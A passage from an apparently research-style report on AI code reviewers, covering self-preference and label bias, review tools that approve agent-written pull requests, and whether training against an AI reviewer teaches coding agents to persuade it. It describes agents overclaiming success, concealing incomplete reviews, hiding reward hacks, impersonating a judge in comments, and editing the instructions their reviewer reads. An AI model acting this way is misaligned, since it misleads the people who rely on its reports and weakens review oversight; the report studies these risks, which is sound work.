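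Claude apparently liked documentation, which it tends to write. That is a preference for explanatory text rather than for what the code does, so it is closer to a framing effect than to favouring its own code. It also fits poorly with the simple explanation that Khullar and colleagues' models recognised their own patches and excused them. But a model may respond to familiar features of its own code without being able to say who wrote it. Barkhordar and Thapa trained a simple classifier that still identified the author of many stripped programs, so the code does contain such features.

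### Telling the reviewer who wrote it

A label saying who produced a piece of work can by itself change a model's verdict, but the effect is usually modest and doesn't always favour work labelled as the model's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten models rated sets of story ingredients. Models had picked the ingredients from a fixed list, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The average rating was 4.9 out of 7 with the label "your own selection" and 4.5 with "another language model", regardless of which model had made the selection.

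This effect is small enough to be compatible with the finding that saying "you wrote this" had little effect on ratings of patches. A gap of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is proportionally about as large as the half point within which the patch ratings typically stayed. Chae and colleagues may have measured a small effect more precisely, and judging story ideas is also more a matter of taste than judging insecure code. A third experiment, *Structured but Fragile* (2026), put other models' names on plans for defending computer networks and, in 108 comparisons, found no general preference for plans labeled with the judge's own name.

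*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) found that the name "Claude" tended to raise scores and "Gemini" tended to lower them, even when Gemini was the judge. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested a current model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on essays. Under a neutral label, it scored essays from its own family 0.34 points higher than its general leniency and the writers' quality would predict. The text mattered far more than the name for this judge, since putting its own family's name on those essays instead of a rival's added only 0.02 points. Claude, by contrast, scored human essays higher under a rival's name than under its own.

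An agent might also have to disclose that an AI wrote the change. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such disclosure using 150 research papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, replacing only each paper's statement on AI use. Six AI reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, rated the papers from 0 to 10.

Telling reviewers that AI had polished the writing or written the code did not significantly change their ratings. When they were told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, Argon's rating fell by 0.48 points and Sonnet's by 0.19, while three of the other reviewers showed no significant change. Every reviewer gave lower ratings when told that AI had done everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash lowered its rating by 4.1 points if it gave only a number, but by 0.5 if it wrote a review first.

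These results suggest that honest disclosure is more likely to lower an agent's chance of approval than to raise it. They may not apply to code, because AI authorship is unusual for conference papers but normal for pull requests in 2026. Familiarity seems to matter at least for people. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), an AI-use label had no detectable effect on 447 engineers. The closest evidence for AI reviewers of code comes from the labelled patches of Khullar and colleagues, since Shahriar and colleagues described only human authors.

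### Is a reviewer from another developer better?

The result of a review depends more on how good the reviewer is than on who wrote the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then review their own and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code. It returned either the original program or a corrected one. The table shows the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

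| Author of the draft | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT's drafts improved under either reviewer. Claude repaired 26 of GPT's 33 failing drafts and GPT repaired 21, so GPT could find many of its own mistakes. Claude's ten failing drafts were harder to improve, and each reviewer repaired three. The main damage came when GPT rewrote Claude's programs and broke 13 that had worked. Always requiring a reviewer from another company would therefore have made Claude's code worse.

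This experiment doesn't measure false approvals directly. The reviewer had to return a program and could not reject one, and Xiang and colleagues suggest this encouraged unnecessary rewriting. At least one repair removed formatting that had stopped the evaluator from reading the program, which has little to do with reviewing the program's logic.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) instead asked reviewers to list the defects in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines recall with precision and is high only if both are. On code, Claude in a new session scored 41%, and GPT-5.4, which also saw the original request, scored 37%. With the same information as Claude, GPT scored 30%. On tutorials, GPT did better, with 41% to Claude's 25%. Over all the material, the difference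 between Claude and GPT was not significant.

A second model can still help because it finds different errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT together found 57% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. But two reviews by GPT did almost as well as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may have come from GPT finding more errors than Claude rather than from combining models from different developers.

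Song also compared Claude's reviews in the original conversation with its reviews in a new session and found almost no difference (27% in the original conversation, 29% in the new session). This is weak evidence against self-attribution bias because separate sessions inserted the errors after Claude had finished writing, so even the review in the original conversation was partly off-policy. The measurements are also rough, because an automatic matcher compared the reviews with error descriptions in Korean, although many of Claude's reviews were in English, and Song couldn't check the records of the Claude sessions against the model's raw output.

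### A description in the reviewer's own style

Nobody seems to have tested the arrangement that matters most for this report, in which one instance of a model writes a change and its description, and another instance reads both in a new conversation. In the baseline condition of Khullar and colleagues, the reviewer saw the patch and the issue it addressed, but no persuasive description by the patch's author. Self-preference experiments compare whole outputs, so they don't isolate how a description affects the review of identical code.

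Two findings suggest that a pull request description written by a model could influence a model reviewer. Claude's preference for its own programs depended on features such as comments and docstrings, and a pull request description is also explanatory text. Leysen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which language models preferred descriptions of the same items when a language model had written them. The effect may be small, though, when the reviewer can check the code directly.

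A fair test would take the same defective changes and have two models describe each one, making the same factual claims. Both models would then review every change under both descriptions. Write a(R, D) for the share of defective changes that reviewer R approves when model D wrote the description. The extra leniency towards a model's own style, summed over the two reviewers, is

[a(1, 1) − a(1, 2)] − [a(2, 1) − a(2, 2)]

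Suppose model 1 approves 30% of the defective changes with its own descriptions and 20% with model 2's, while model 2 approves 28% with model 1's descriptions and 20% with its own. Model 1's descriptions then raise approvals by 10 points when model 1 reviews and by 8 points when model 2 reviews. The estimated bias towards its own descriptions is 10 − 8 = 2 points, rather than the 10 points that model 1's approvals alone would suggest. Model 1's descriptions would be persuasive to both reviewers, so using a reviewer from another developer would hardly reduce the false approvals.

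## What happens in real repositories where agents write the descriptions?

Several review tools in use in 2026 read the coding agent's description of a change, and some can approve the change. Clear mismatches between description and code seem uncommon. One large study found them in roughly 2% of agent-written pull requests, but it couldn't detect a subtle falsehood like the one in our export example. There seem to be no public figures on how often a misleading description has led to a false approval in ordinary use.

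### What the tools read and what they can decide

GitHub's Copilot is both a coding agent and a reviewer, and the pull request description passes from one to the other. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the coding agent updates the description after its first run to describe its changes. The reviewer's prompt then combines the diff with context such as the title and this description. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an in-house system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers report to a coordinator model. The coordinator reads the description, people's comments and its own earlier findings before it decides. Neither account of the prompt mentions commit messages, though Cloudflare's specialised reviewers can search the repository.

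Other tools differ in whether they can approve changes. The product Anthropic announced in March only comments, according to its documentation, *Code Review*. Approvals come from the separate beta feature described earlier. CodeRabbit, which sells a dedicated AI reviewer, documents an automatic approval feature that is off by default.

| Reviewer | Accompanying text it reads | What it can decide |
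|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Title, description, project instructions | Only comments by default, but can approve if an administrator allows it |
| Cloudflare's system | Description, comments, earlier findings, project instructions | Approves, withdraws approval or blocks the merge |
| CodeRabbit | Contributors' text | Only comments by default, but can approve or request changes if a project turns this on |
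| Anthropic's Code Review | Project instructions | Only comments |

Copilot only recently gained the ability to approve pull requests, which GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September as a public preview. Where administrators turn it on, Copilot's approval counts toward the number that the project requires. Administrators can restrict it to certain files, and new commits cancel an earlier approval. Every Copilot review now shows Copilot's assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, even where its approval wouldn't count.

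CodeRabbit's automatic approval feature approves changes but doesn't merge them, and a project that wants a person to look at every change has to enforce this through the rules of its code-hosting site. An approval also doesn't always mean that the AI has read the code. When automatic approvals are on, authors can request approval of their own changes in a comment, and CodeRabbit can grant the request before it has finished reviewing the latest commit. Projects can turn this off or set a risk limit, which makes a completed review compulsory.

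Normally only the operator controls task framing, not the submitter, but Copilot is a partial exception. According to GitHub's guide to Copilot reviews, the reviewer reads the project's instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that developers can test new instructions in the same pull request. A coding agent that edited the instruction file as part of its change would therefore also change its reviewer's instructions, although the edit would appear in the diff, where somebody might notice it.

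Cloudflare deliberately biased its rules towards approval. An otherwise clean change with a single warning is approved with comments, and only a critical finding or a risk to production blocks the merge. The system chooses the depth of review from the number of changed lines and files and from whether a file's path looks security-related, so a submitter can't get a lighter review by calling a change small. But the export change really is small, with one line removed and one added, so it would go to the coordinator and one general reviewer, and the coordinator would run on a cheaper model than usual.

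Text written after the review can also change the outcome. If a developer answers a finding with "won't fix" or "acknowledged", Cloudflare's system treats the finding as resolved. If the developer disagrees, the coordinator reads the reason and either drops the finding or argues back. The snippet experiments showed a model the code and accompanying text only once, so they don't cover this kind of exchange. Suppose the reviewer flags our shortened loop and the coding agent replies that the last row is only a total. The coordinator would then have to check the claim in the repository or accept it unchecked.

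Cloudflare also strips descriptions of any tags that might let a submitter's text pass for part of the system's own prompt. This defends against prompt injection, but it does not remove an ordinary sentence saying that the change fixes a bug.

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 pull requests, and people overrode it on 288 of those requests (0.6%). The low override rate suggests that developers tolerated its decisions, but it provides little evidence about false approvals, because nobody needs to override a reviewer that approved their change. Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review, partly because the AI reviewers often lack information about why a program is designed the way it is.

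### When agents also merge

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product built at OpenAI in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote everything, including the tests, the CI configuration and the review comments. In five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests. People may review a change but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, requests reviews from other agents, revises until all the agent reviewers approve, and often merges the result itself.

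Under that arrangement, "all tests pass" refers to tests an agent wrote and a CI system an agent configured. Revising until every reviewer is satisfied is a good rule only if the revisions improve the code, but an agent could also satisfy a reviewer by explaining the code better without changing it.

The team does have checks that don't rely on anyone's description. Codex can start the application, reproduce a reported bug, and record one video of the bug and another after the fix. For the export change, a comparable check would export a few records and count the rows. Lopopolo warns that this way of working depends heavily on the tooling the team built, and that other projects shouldn't expect it to work without a similar investment.

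The rest of OpenAI may still work differently. OpenAI says Codex was reviewing every internal pull request by December 2025, but people may have been approving them too.

### AI reviewers on agent-written changes

In public repositories, whether a product reviews its own agent's work depends mostly on the product. Among the AI-reviewed pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified, Copilot reviewed 95.7% of those it had written, Codex reviewed 54.1% of its own, and Claude Code reviewed 0.5% of its own.

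According to GitHub's guide to reviewing Copilot's output, if a project requires approvals, the approval of the person who had Copilot write the change doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve it. The September announcement mentions no similar rule against Copilot approving changes it wrote.

The comment counts don't suggest that products review their own work more leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those by other products. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own pull requests, while Codex commented about equally on both. However, a minority of heavily commented pull requests accounts for most of these gaps, and products' own pull requests may differ from the others in size, programming language and project. A reviewer can also leave many comments on a change and miss its only serious bug. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb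 had no record of which changes were defective, so their data can't show how often one AI wrongly approved another's work.

Studies of real repositories also can't separate a description's influence from the code's. CodeRabbit suggested restructuring in 35.0% of its comments on Claude Code's pull requests and 10.5% of those on Copilot's. The two agents may write different code, work on different tasks or describe their work differently, and any of these could produce such a gap.

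### How accurate are the descriptions?

Most agent-written descriptions are at least roughly accurate, as far as a crude automatic check can tell. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, ran such a check on 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents, from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. They gave each description a consistency score between 0 and 1:

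score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Scope compares the length of the description with the amount of code that changed. The file-type part checks whether the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, changed. The last part checks whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch, and 406 descriptions (1.7%) scored that low.

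To test the score, two of them read 600 of the pull requests and judged the descriptions themselves. The published accuracy figures imply that they found 42 clear mismatches, of which the score had flagged 23 and missed 19. It had also flagged 8 descriptions that they didn't consider clear mismatches. So the true rate is probably above 1.7%. If descriptions that passed the check were wrong as often in the whole collection as in this sample (19 of 569), the overall rate would be about 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the sample had a larger share of low-scoring descriptions.

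The method never runs the code or checks whether a fix works, so its score can't detect the kind of falsehood that would matter most to a reviewer. The description "Fixes an off-by-one error in export" could get full marks even if the change creates the bug, because it is a suitable length for a one-line change, mentions no unchanged files and sounds like a bug fix. Adding "all tests pass" might lower the score if the check treated this as a claim to have changed test files. The description would then get zero for file types and score 0.6, just below the threshold, for a reason unrelated to the bug.

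The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly inconsistent descriptions by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or placeholder text. Five rarer types made up the rest.

Many of these descriptions probably come from failed jobs rather than misrepresenting finished ones. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 seriously mismatched descriptions, and 74% of its inconsistencies were claims about changes that weren't in the code. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent announces a plan and then fails, its description is false, but a reviewer who opens the diff will find little or nothing to approve. Descriptions that omit changes are closer to framing, since mentioning only the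 harmless part of a change could draw attention away from the rest.

### Why mismatched changes merge less often

Projects merged 28.3% of the pull requests with seriously mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. The figures for individual agents suggest that this gap is not simply due to reviewers catching bad descriptions.

| Agent | Merged, no serious mismatch | Merged, serious mismatch | Serious mismatches |
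|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 59.4% | 3.4% | 234 |
| OpenAI Codex | 87.2% | 62.5% | 128 |
| Cursor | 73.3% | 67.7% | 31 |
| Devin | 58.3% | 45.5% | 11 |
| Claude Code | 69.3% | 50.0% | 2 |

Copilot accounts for much of the overall gap. For the other four agents together, projects merged 107 of the 172 mismatched pull requests (62%) and 82% of the rest, by my calculation from these figures. That gap is 20 percentage points, compared with 52 for all five agents. Gong and colleagues still found an association after controlling for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, so Copilot's failed jobs can't be the whole explanation.

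Cursor's most common inconsistency was leaving significant changes out of the description, and its mismatched pull requests merged almost as often as the others. Perhaps reviewers notice when a described change is missing from the code more easily than when the code contains a change that wasn't described, but 31 cases are only weak evidence for this.

Mismatched pull requests that merged took longer, an average of 55.8 hours compared with 16.0 for other merged pull requests. But each agent's average is below 40 hours, so a few very slow cases probably produced much of the overall difference.

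The low merge rate can't show that framing fails, because the study counts only the misleading descriptions that its score detects, and reviewers would probably notice many of the same ones. Suppose 1,000 defective changes have misleading descriptions. In 200, the description is obviously wrong, and reviewers merge 25%. In the other 800, it is plausible, and reviewers merge 85%. A study that detects only the obvious cases would find a merge rate of 25%, when the true rate is 73%. It would also count the 800 plausible cases among the accurate descriptions, where their high merge rate would look like evidence that changes with honest descriptions usually get merged.

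Whether a pull request was merged is also poor evidence of what a reviewer believed. Most of the agent-written pull requests in the collection Gong and colleagues drew on had no recorded review, so many may have been merged without anyone carefully reading the description or the code. Maintainers may also reject a sound change because they no longer want the feature. Because the pull requests differ in both code and description, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

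Experiments can isolate the effect of a description by keeping the code change the same. In tests on whole repositories, *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) found that review agents could reject a change under one description and approve the identical change under another, though stronger models were more robust. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported claims of authority did little to win approval, but a persistent submitter could still get it. Both studies are about deliberate deception, so they don't show how often an ordinary coding agent's mistaken description misleads a reviewer.

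### What an AI review does to the next human reviewer

Where people still make the final decision, they usually see the AI's review first. In the pull requests for which Selvanayagam and Ghaleb had usable timestamps, the median wait for the first AI review was 4.7 minutes when the reviewing product had also written the change and 1.2 minutes when a different product had written it. If the description has swayed the AI reviewer, the human reviewer may read both the description and a review that seems to confirm it.

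Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested whether an AI review changes which problems people find. They planted problems, from duplicated code to logic errors, in small Java and Python programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all professionals. In a third of the reviews, the developer had no help. In another third, the developer started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the rest, the developer started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but presented it as an AI's.

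Developers kept, on average, 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised, and they tended to focus on the parts of the code it had flagged. Those who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those who reviewed without help, although they reported more issues per review (11.8 against 7.7). Most of the additional issues were minor. The AI reviews saved no time and didn't make the developers more confident.

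GPT-4's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from these reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who had no help. Since developers working alone could find half of the problems, those who started from a review could presumably have found a good number of the ones GPT-4 missed, but they found few. GPT-4 missed, for example, a serious error in a program that was meant to convert numbers to hexadecimal (base 16) but used base 8.

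Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review biased the developers. I find this plausible, but the experiment is small. In their statistical model, the odds of finding a planted problem were almost identical with and without GPT-4's review, but the standard error is large enough that the review could have halved or doubled them. Spadini and colleagues also found no clear sign of distraction when human reviewers saw a single correct comment about another bug. A list of nine issues, many of them trivial, may take up more of a reviewer's attention than one useful comment does.

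Relying on the AI sometimes helps. Developers who received the complete list kept nearly all of it and so reported nearly every planted problem. An AI reviewer from late 2026 should come closer to that list than GPT-4 did. It also may not raise many trivial issues, since Cloudflare's system reports about 1.2 findings per review. The harm would come from the defects the newer reviewer still misses, because the person reading its review may have stopped looking for others. If its only comment on the export change were about a variable name, the human reviewer might discuss the name and never count the records.

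Nobody in the experiment had to approve or reject a program, so it doesn't measure the effect of an AI's approval. Copilot's new readiness assessment is closer to the invented difficulty scores that shifted people's ratings in the anchoring experiments, because it gives a conclusion before the reader has formed one. Suppose, for example, that an AI reviewer wrongly approves 20% of defective changes, and a person working alone would wrongly approve 30% of those. If the person ignores the AI's verdict, together they let through 6% of defective changes (0.2 × 0.3). If seeing the AI's approval doubles the person's error rate to 60%, they let through 12%. The human check still helps, since the AI alone would let through 20%, but it now catches 8% of defective changes instead of 14%.

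Human review may not have been very thorough to begin with. Before Anthropic introduced AI review, 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments, and afterwards 54% did. The company's customers reported that many of their pull requests were skimmed rather than read closely. Developers in an experiment probably read more carefully, because they know that researchers will examine their work. For a team that mostly skims, an AI review could catch far more defects than it causes people to miss by distracting them.

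Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments. This would keep the two judgments independent, but the team would have to hold back a review that is often ready within minutes, and human reviewers would first have to read the change without AI help.

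## Could training teach coding agents to persuade the reviewer?

It could, if training rewards an AI reviewer's approval and the reviewer reads what the agent writes about its own work. Language models trained to satisfy an AI judge on mathematics and science questions have learned to praise their own answers, and coding agents already overstate what they have done. But no published study seems to have trained a coding agent against a reviewer that read its pull request descriptions, so the case for this risk rests on evidence from other tasks and on how training works.

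### How approval shapes a description

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A common version, called GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. In the notation of *ExecuCritic* (2026), attempt i gets the value

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the attempt's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive value and lowers it for attempts with a negative one.

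Suppose an agent attempts the export task four times and writes the same faulty loop each time. An AI reviewer gives 0.4 to the three attempts with a plain description and 0.8 to the one with a reassuring description. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.58 for each plain attempt and +1.73 for the reassuring one. Since the code was identical, the agent can only learn to write the reassuring description. A weak preference would have the same effect. If the reviewer had given the fourth attempt 0.41, the four values would be the same, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the difference between the scores.

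For training to teach persuasion, the agent only has to write the reassuring sentence occasionally, and the reviewer has to prefer it slightly. The agent doesn't need to intend anything or know that the loop is wrong.

A filter has a similar effect if developers train the model on whatever passes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes one such step for web pages. The model made four attempts, an AI judge picked the best, and the model then trained on the chosen attempts. A company might also use a reviewer only to choose which of several finished changes to submit. The agent would learn nothing from that choice, but the chosen change would still tend to be the one with the more persuasive text.

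### Choosing the best of 16

A simple model shows how much framing can lower the quality of the selected code. An agent produces 16 candidate changes, and the reviewer keeps the one with the highest score. The score is the quality of the code plus the effect of the framing. The two are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and f for framing.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average. The expected gains over a randomly chosen candidate are therefore

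quality gain = 1.77 / √(1 + f²)

framing gain = 1.77 × f² / √(1 + f²)

| How much framing varies (f) | Quality gain | Framing gain | Gain in the reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (0) | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| As much as quality (1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Twice as much as quality (2) | 0.79 | 3.16 | 3.95 |

The code improves less than half as much in the last row as in the first, but the reviewer's score rises more than twice as much. An operator who watched only the score would conclude that this set-up worked best. Making up the loss would take many more candidates. With f at 2, the best of 1,000 candidates gains 1.45 in quality, which is less than the best of 16 gains when framing doesn't vary.

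This model assumes that quality and framing are independent, so selection always improves the code. But an agent that has failed at a task may have more reason to write a reassuring account than one that has succeeded. If quality and framing have a correlation of −0.5 and f is 2, the quality gain is zero, and with a stronger negative correlation the reviewer picks code that is worse than average. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay about work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, reports a similar pattern, in which runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better to AI reviewers. The essay describes one user's experience on unusually difficult tasks and does not measure the effect.

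Nobody has measured f for pull requests. The three commercial models in the main framing experiment reacted little to most reassuring claims about authors and checks, so they would fall near the first row. But that experiment tested only a few sentences, all written by researchers, whereas training tries many thousands and keeps the ones that work.

Some coding systems already use AI to choose among attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes one in which a model compares several attempts at a task and submits the one with the highest score. *R2E-Gym* (2025) found that verifiers that judged attempts without running the code relied heavily on the agent's written thoughts, sometimes more than on the final patch. Confident notes could therefore help a faulty patch win, even though the agent didn't write them to persuade anyone.

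### Emphasis, overclaiming and deception

A description can win unearned approval without containing a lie. In selective emphasis, every statement is true, but the agent leaves out what would worry the reader. For example, it reports that the export tests pass but doesn't mention that none of them checks the row count.

Learned overclaiming is a habit of reporting more than the agent did or found out. The agent writes "checked the exported file" without having opened one, because similar sentences have earned approval before, and it may not intend to mislead anyone. In deliberate deception, the agent has found that a loop in its code drops a record and words the description to hide this from the reviewer.

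All three can earn the same reward, so a reviewer's scores can't show which one training has produced. The boundaries between them are also unclear in practice. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), coding agents submitted code with a reward hack, a trick that earns the reward without doing the task properly. In their written reasoning, the agents left out the trick or presented it as legitimate. The same model recognised such tricks as hacks but made excuses for them when judging its own actions.

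Training may also make an overclaiming model worse at noticing overclaims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models only for persuading. The models found misleading shortcuts, and training could also weaken their ability to detect fabricated claims. Describing honest and dishonest strategies in the prompt did not solve the problem for long while the reward stayed the same.

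### Models trained to satisfy a judge

The best-known evidence concerns human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small coding model on programming problems and had ten students judge programs it wrote before and after training. The students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

The students approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the share of correct programs had barely changed. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, they approved 47.9% of its programs, up from 29.6%.

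The students saw no description of the code, so the persuasion was in the code itself. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not for winning the students' approval. They chose this reward because people checking programs mostly write simple tests. When they instead rewarded a model for passing all the tests, it misled people far less often.

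In another experiment, on reading comprehension, the reward did come from a model of human preferences, and the trained model had to argue for its answers. People accepted 70.2% of its wrong answers, up from 46.7% before training, partly because it invented more convincing evidence. This task is closer to writing a persuasive description, but it didn't involve code.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It was nearly perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own model. A test for planned sabotage may therefore miss overclaiming that a model learned in training.

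With AI judges, the effect can be stronger. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked at about 73% and then fell. The trained model used authoritative language and inserted comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Although the judge never changed during training, its assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

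Unsupported claims of quality can be enough to persuade an AI judge. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on science questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. One answer earned a perfect score by describing a derivation that it didn't contain and adding, "The response meets the rubric criteria." Another model's answer, which included equations, scored 0.648.

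By the end of training, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for self-description of this kind. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, instructing it to give no credit for claims alone. The model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the original score had depended on the claims.

The same search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's answers, although both models had trained on the same reward. Before that, the first model had learned by copying finished answers that a stronger model had written to satisfy the criteria. The second had written its own answers and received word-by-word guidance from the stronger model. This difference in starting point may have mattered so much because reinforcement learning can only amplify phrases that a model sometimes produces.

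A better judge makes it harder for training to teach persuasion, but doesn't rule it out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), stronger judges made fewer mistakes in applying the criteria. But the trained model still beat the untrained one on the criteria and lost to it when judges compared their answers as a whole.

AI judges in coding experiments have mostly scored the code rather than what the agent said about it. In *The Verification Horizon*, models trained against judges that scored source code and screenshots learned to write longer and longer web pages, which scored better. *SWE-RM* (2025) comes closer to testing review of real code changes. It used a reward model that runs no tests to help train a software agent, and that agent resolved 3 percentage points more issues on SWE-bench Verified than one trained only on test results. Training on a model's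 approval can therefore improve real performance, but the result doesn't show whether the agent's wording also became more persuasive.

Some models are also already trained on people's reactions to what an agent tells them. The Qwen team collected 125,528 records of software engineers working with a coding assistant and trained models on the approval or rejection implied by the engineers' replies. If an engineer accepted a result and moved on to a new request, that could count as approval. The team argues that users are hard to fool because they care whether the code works. That is reasonable when users find out whether it works before they reply, but a customer might discover the missing record in the export weeks later.

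### False claims of success by coding agents

Coding agents often claim more than their own records support. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real sessions with the commands and results that preceded them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or unsupported. That rate is far higher than the roughly 2% of pull request descriptions with a serious mismatch, mainly because Yang and colleagues checked individual claims against records of the work.

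Yang and colleagues also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and 69% of these overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that a change would create missing database tables before other code needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Only after the user complained did the agent find that its new routine discarded every block of database commands because each began with a comment. A reviewer of the export change could similarly see a real edit with a sincere-sounding claim that it does the opposite of its actual effect.

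In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an agent as overclaiming if its final response reports work that its own record contradicts, whether or not it meant to mislead. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, including code for a billing service and a payments service, and to report how thorough their reviews were. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't cover every file, and in 80.4% of those runs it concealed the gap or claimed that there wasn't one.

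| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |

Grok would look the most honest of these four if we counted only explicit false claims, but it didn't mention most of its gaps. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that covered every file. These agents were acting as reviewers, so an AI reviewer's statement that it has checked the whole change also needs to be verified.

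Errors in agents' reports tend to favour the agent. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could build and improve other agents. The records contradicted nine of the agents' final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Rewarding agents for seeming successful would produce this pattern, but so would honest mistakes. An agent normally stops when it believes it has finished, so if it is wrong about its progress at that point, it has usually overestimated it.

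None of these studies shows that training caused the overclaiming. Redwood Research's essay attributes it mainly to poor rewards on tasks that are hard to check, and reports that misleading write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers even when the reviewers had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. The essay reports no clear and obviously intentional lies by Anthropic's models. When asked whether they had followed all the instructions, the models typically admitted at once that they hadn't. These admissions fit learned overclaiming better than a plan to deceive, since an agent with such a plan would have a reason to keep to its story.

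The most direct evidence that training plays a part comes from OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tracked the model through reinforcement learning for capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly chose what the grader would prefer over what other authorities wanted. The researchers then trained a late version on documents written to teach it that graders reward finishing a task over honesty. It broke an explicit commitment to honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9% after documents that taught the opposite. The 87% isn't an estimate of ordinary behaviour, because the researchers instilled those beliefs, but it suggests that a coding agent's honesty can depend on what it has learned about the grader.

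### Why training might not have this effect

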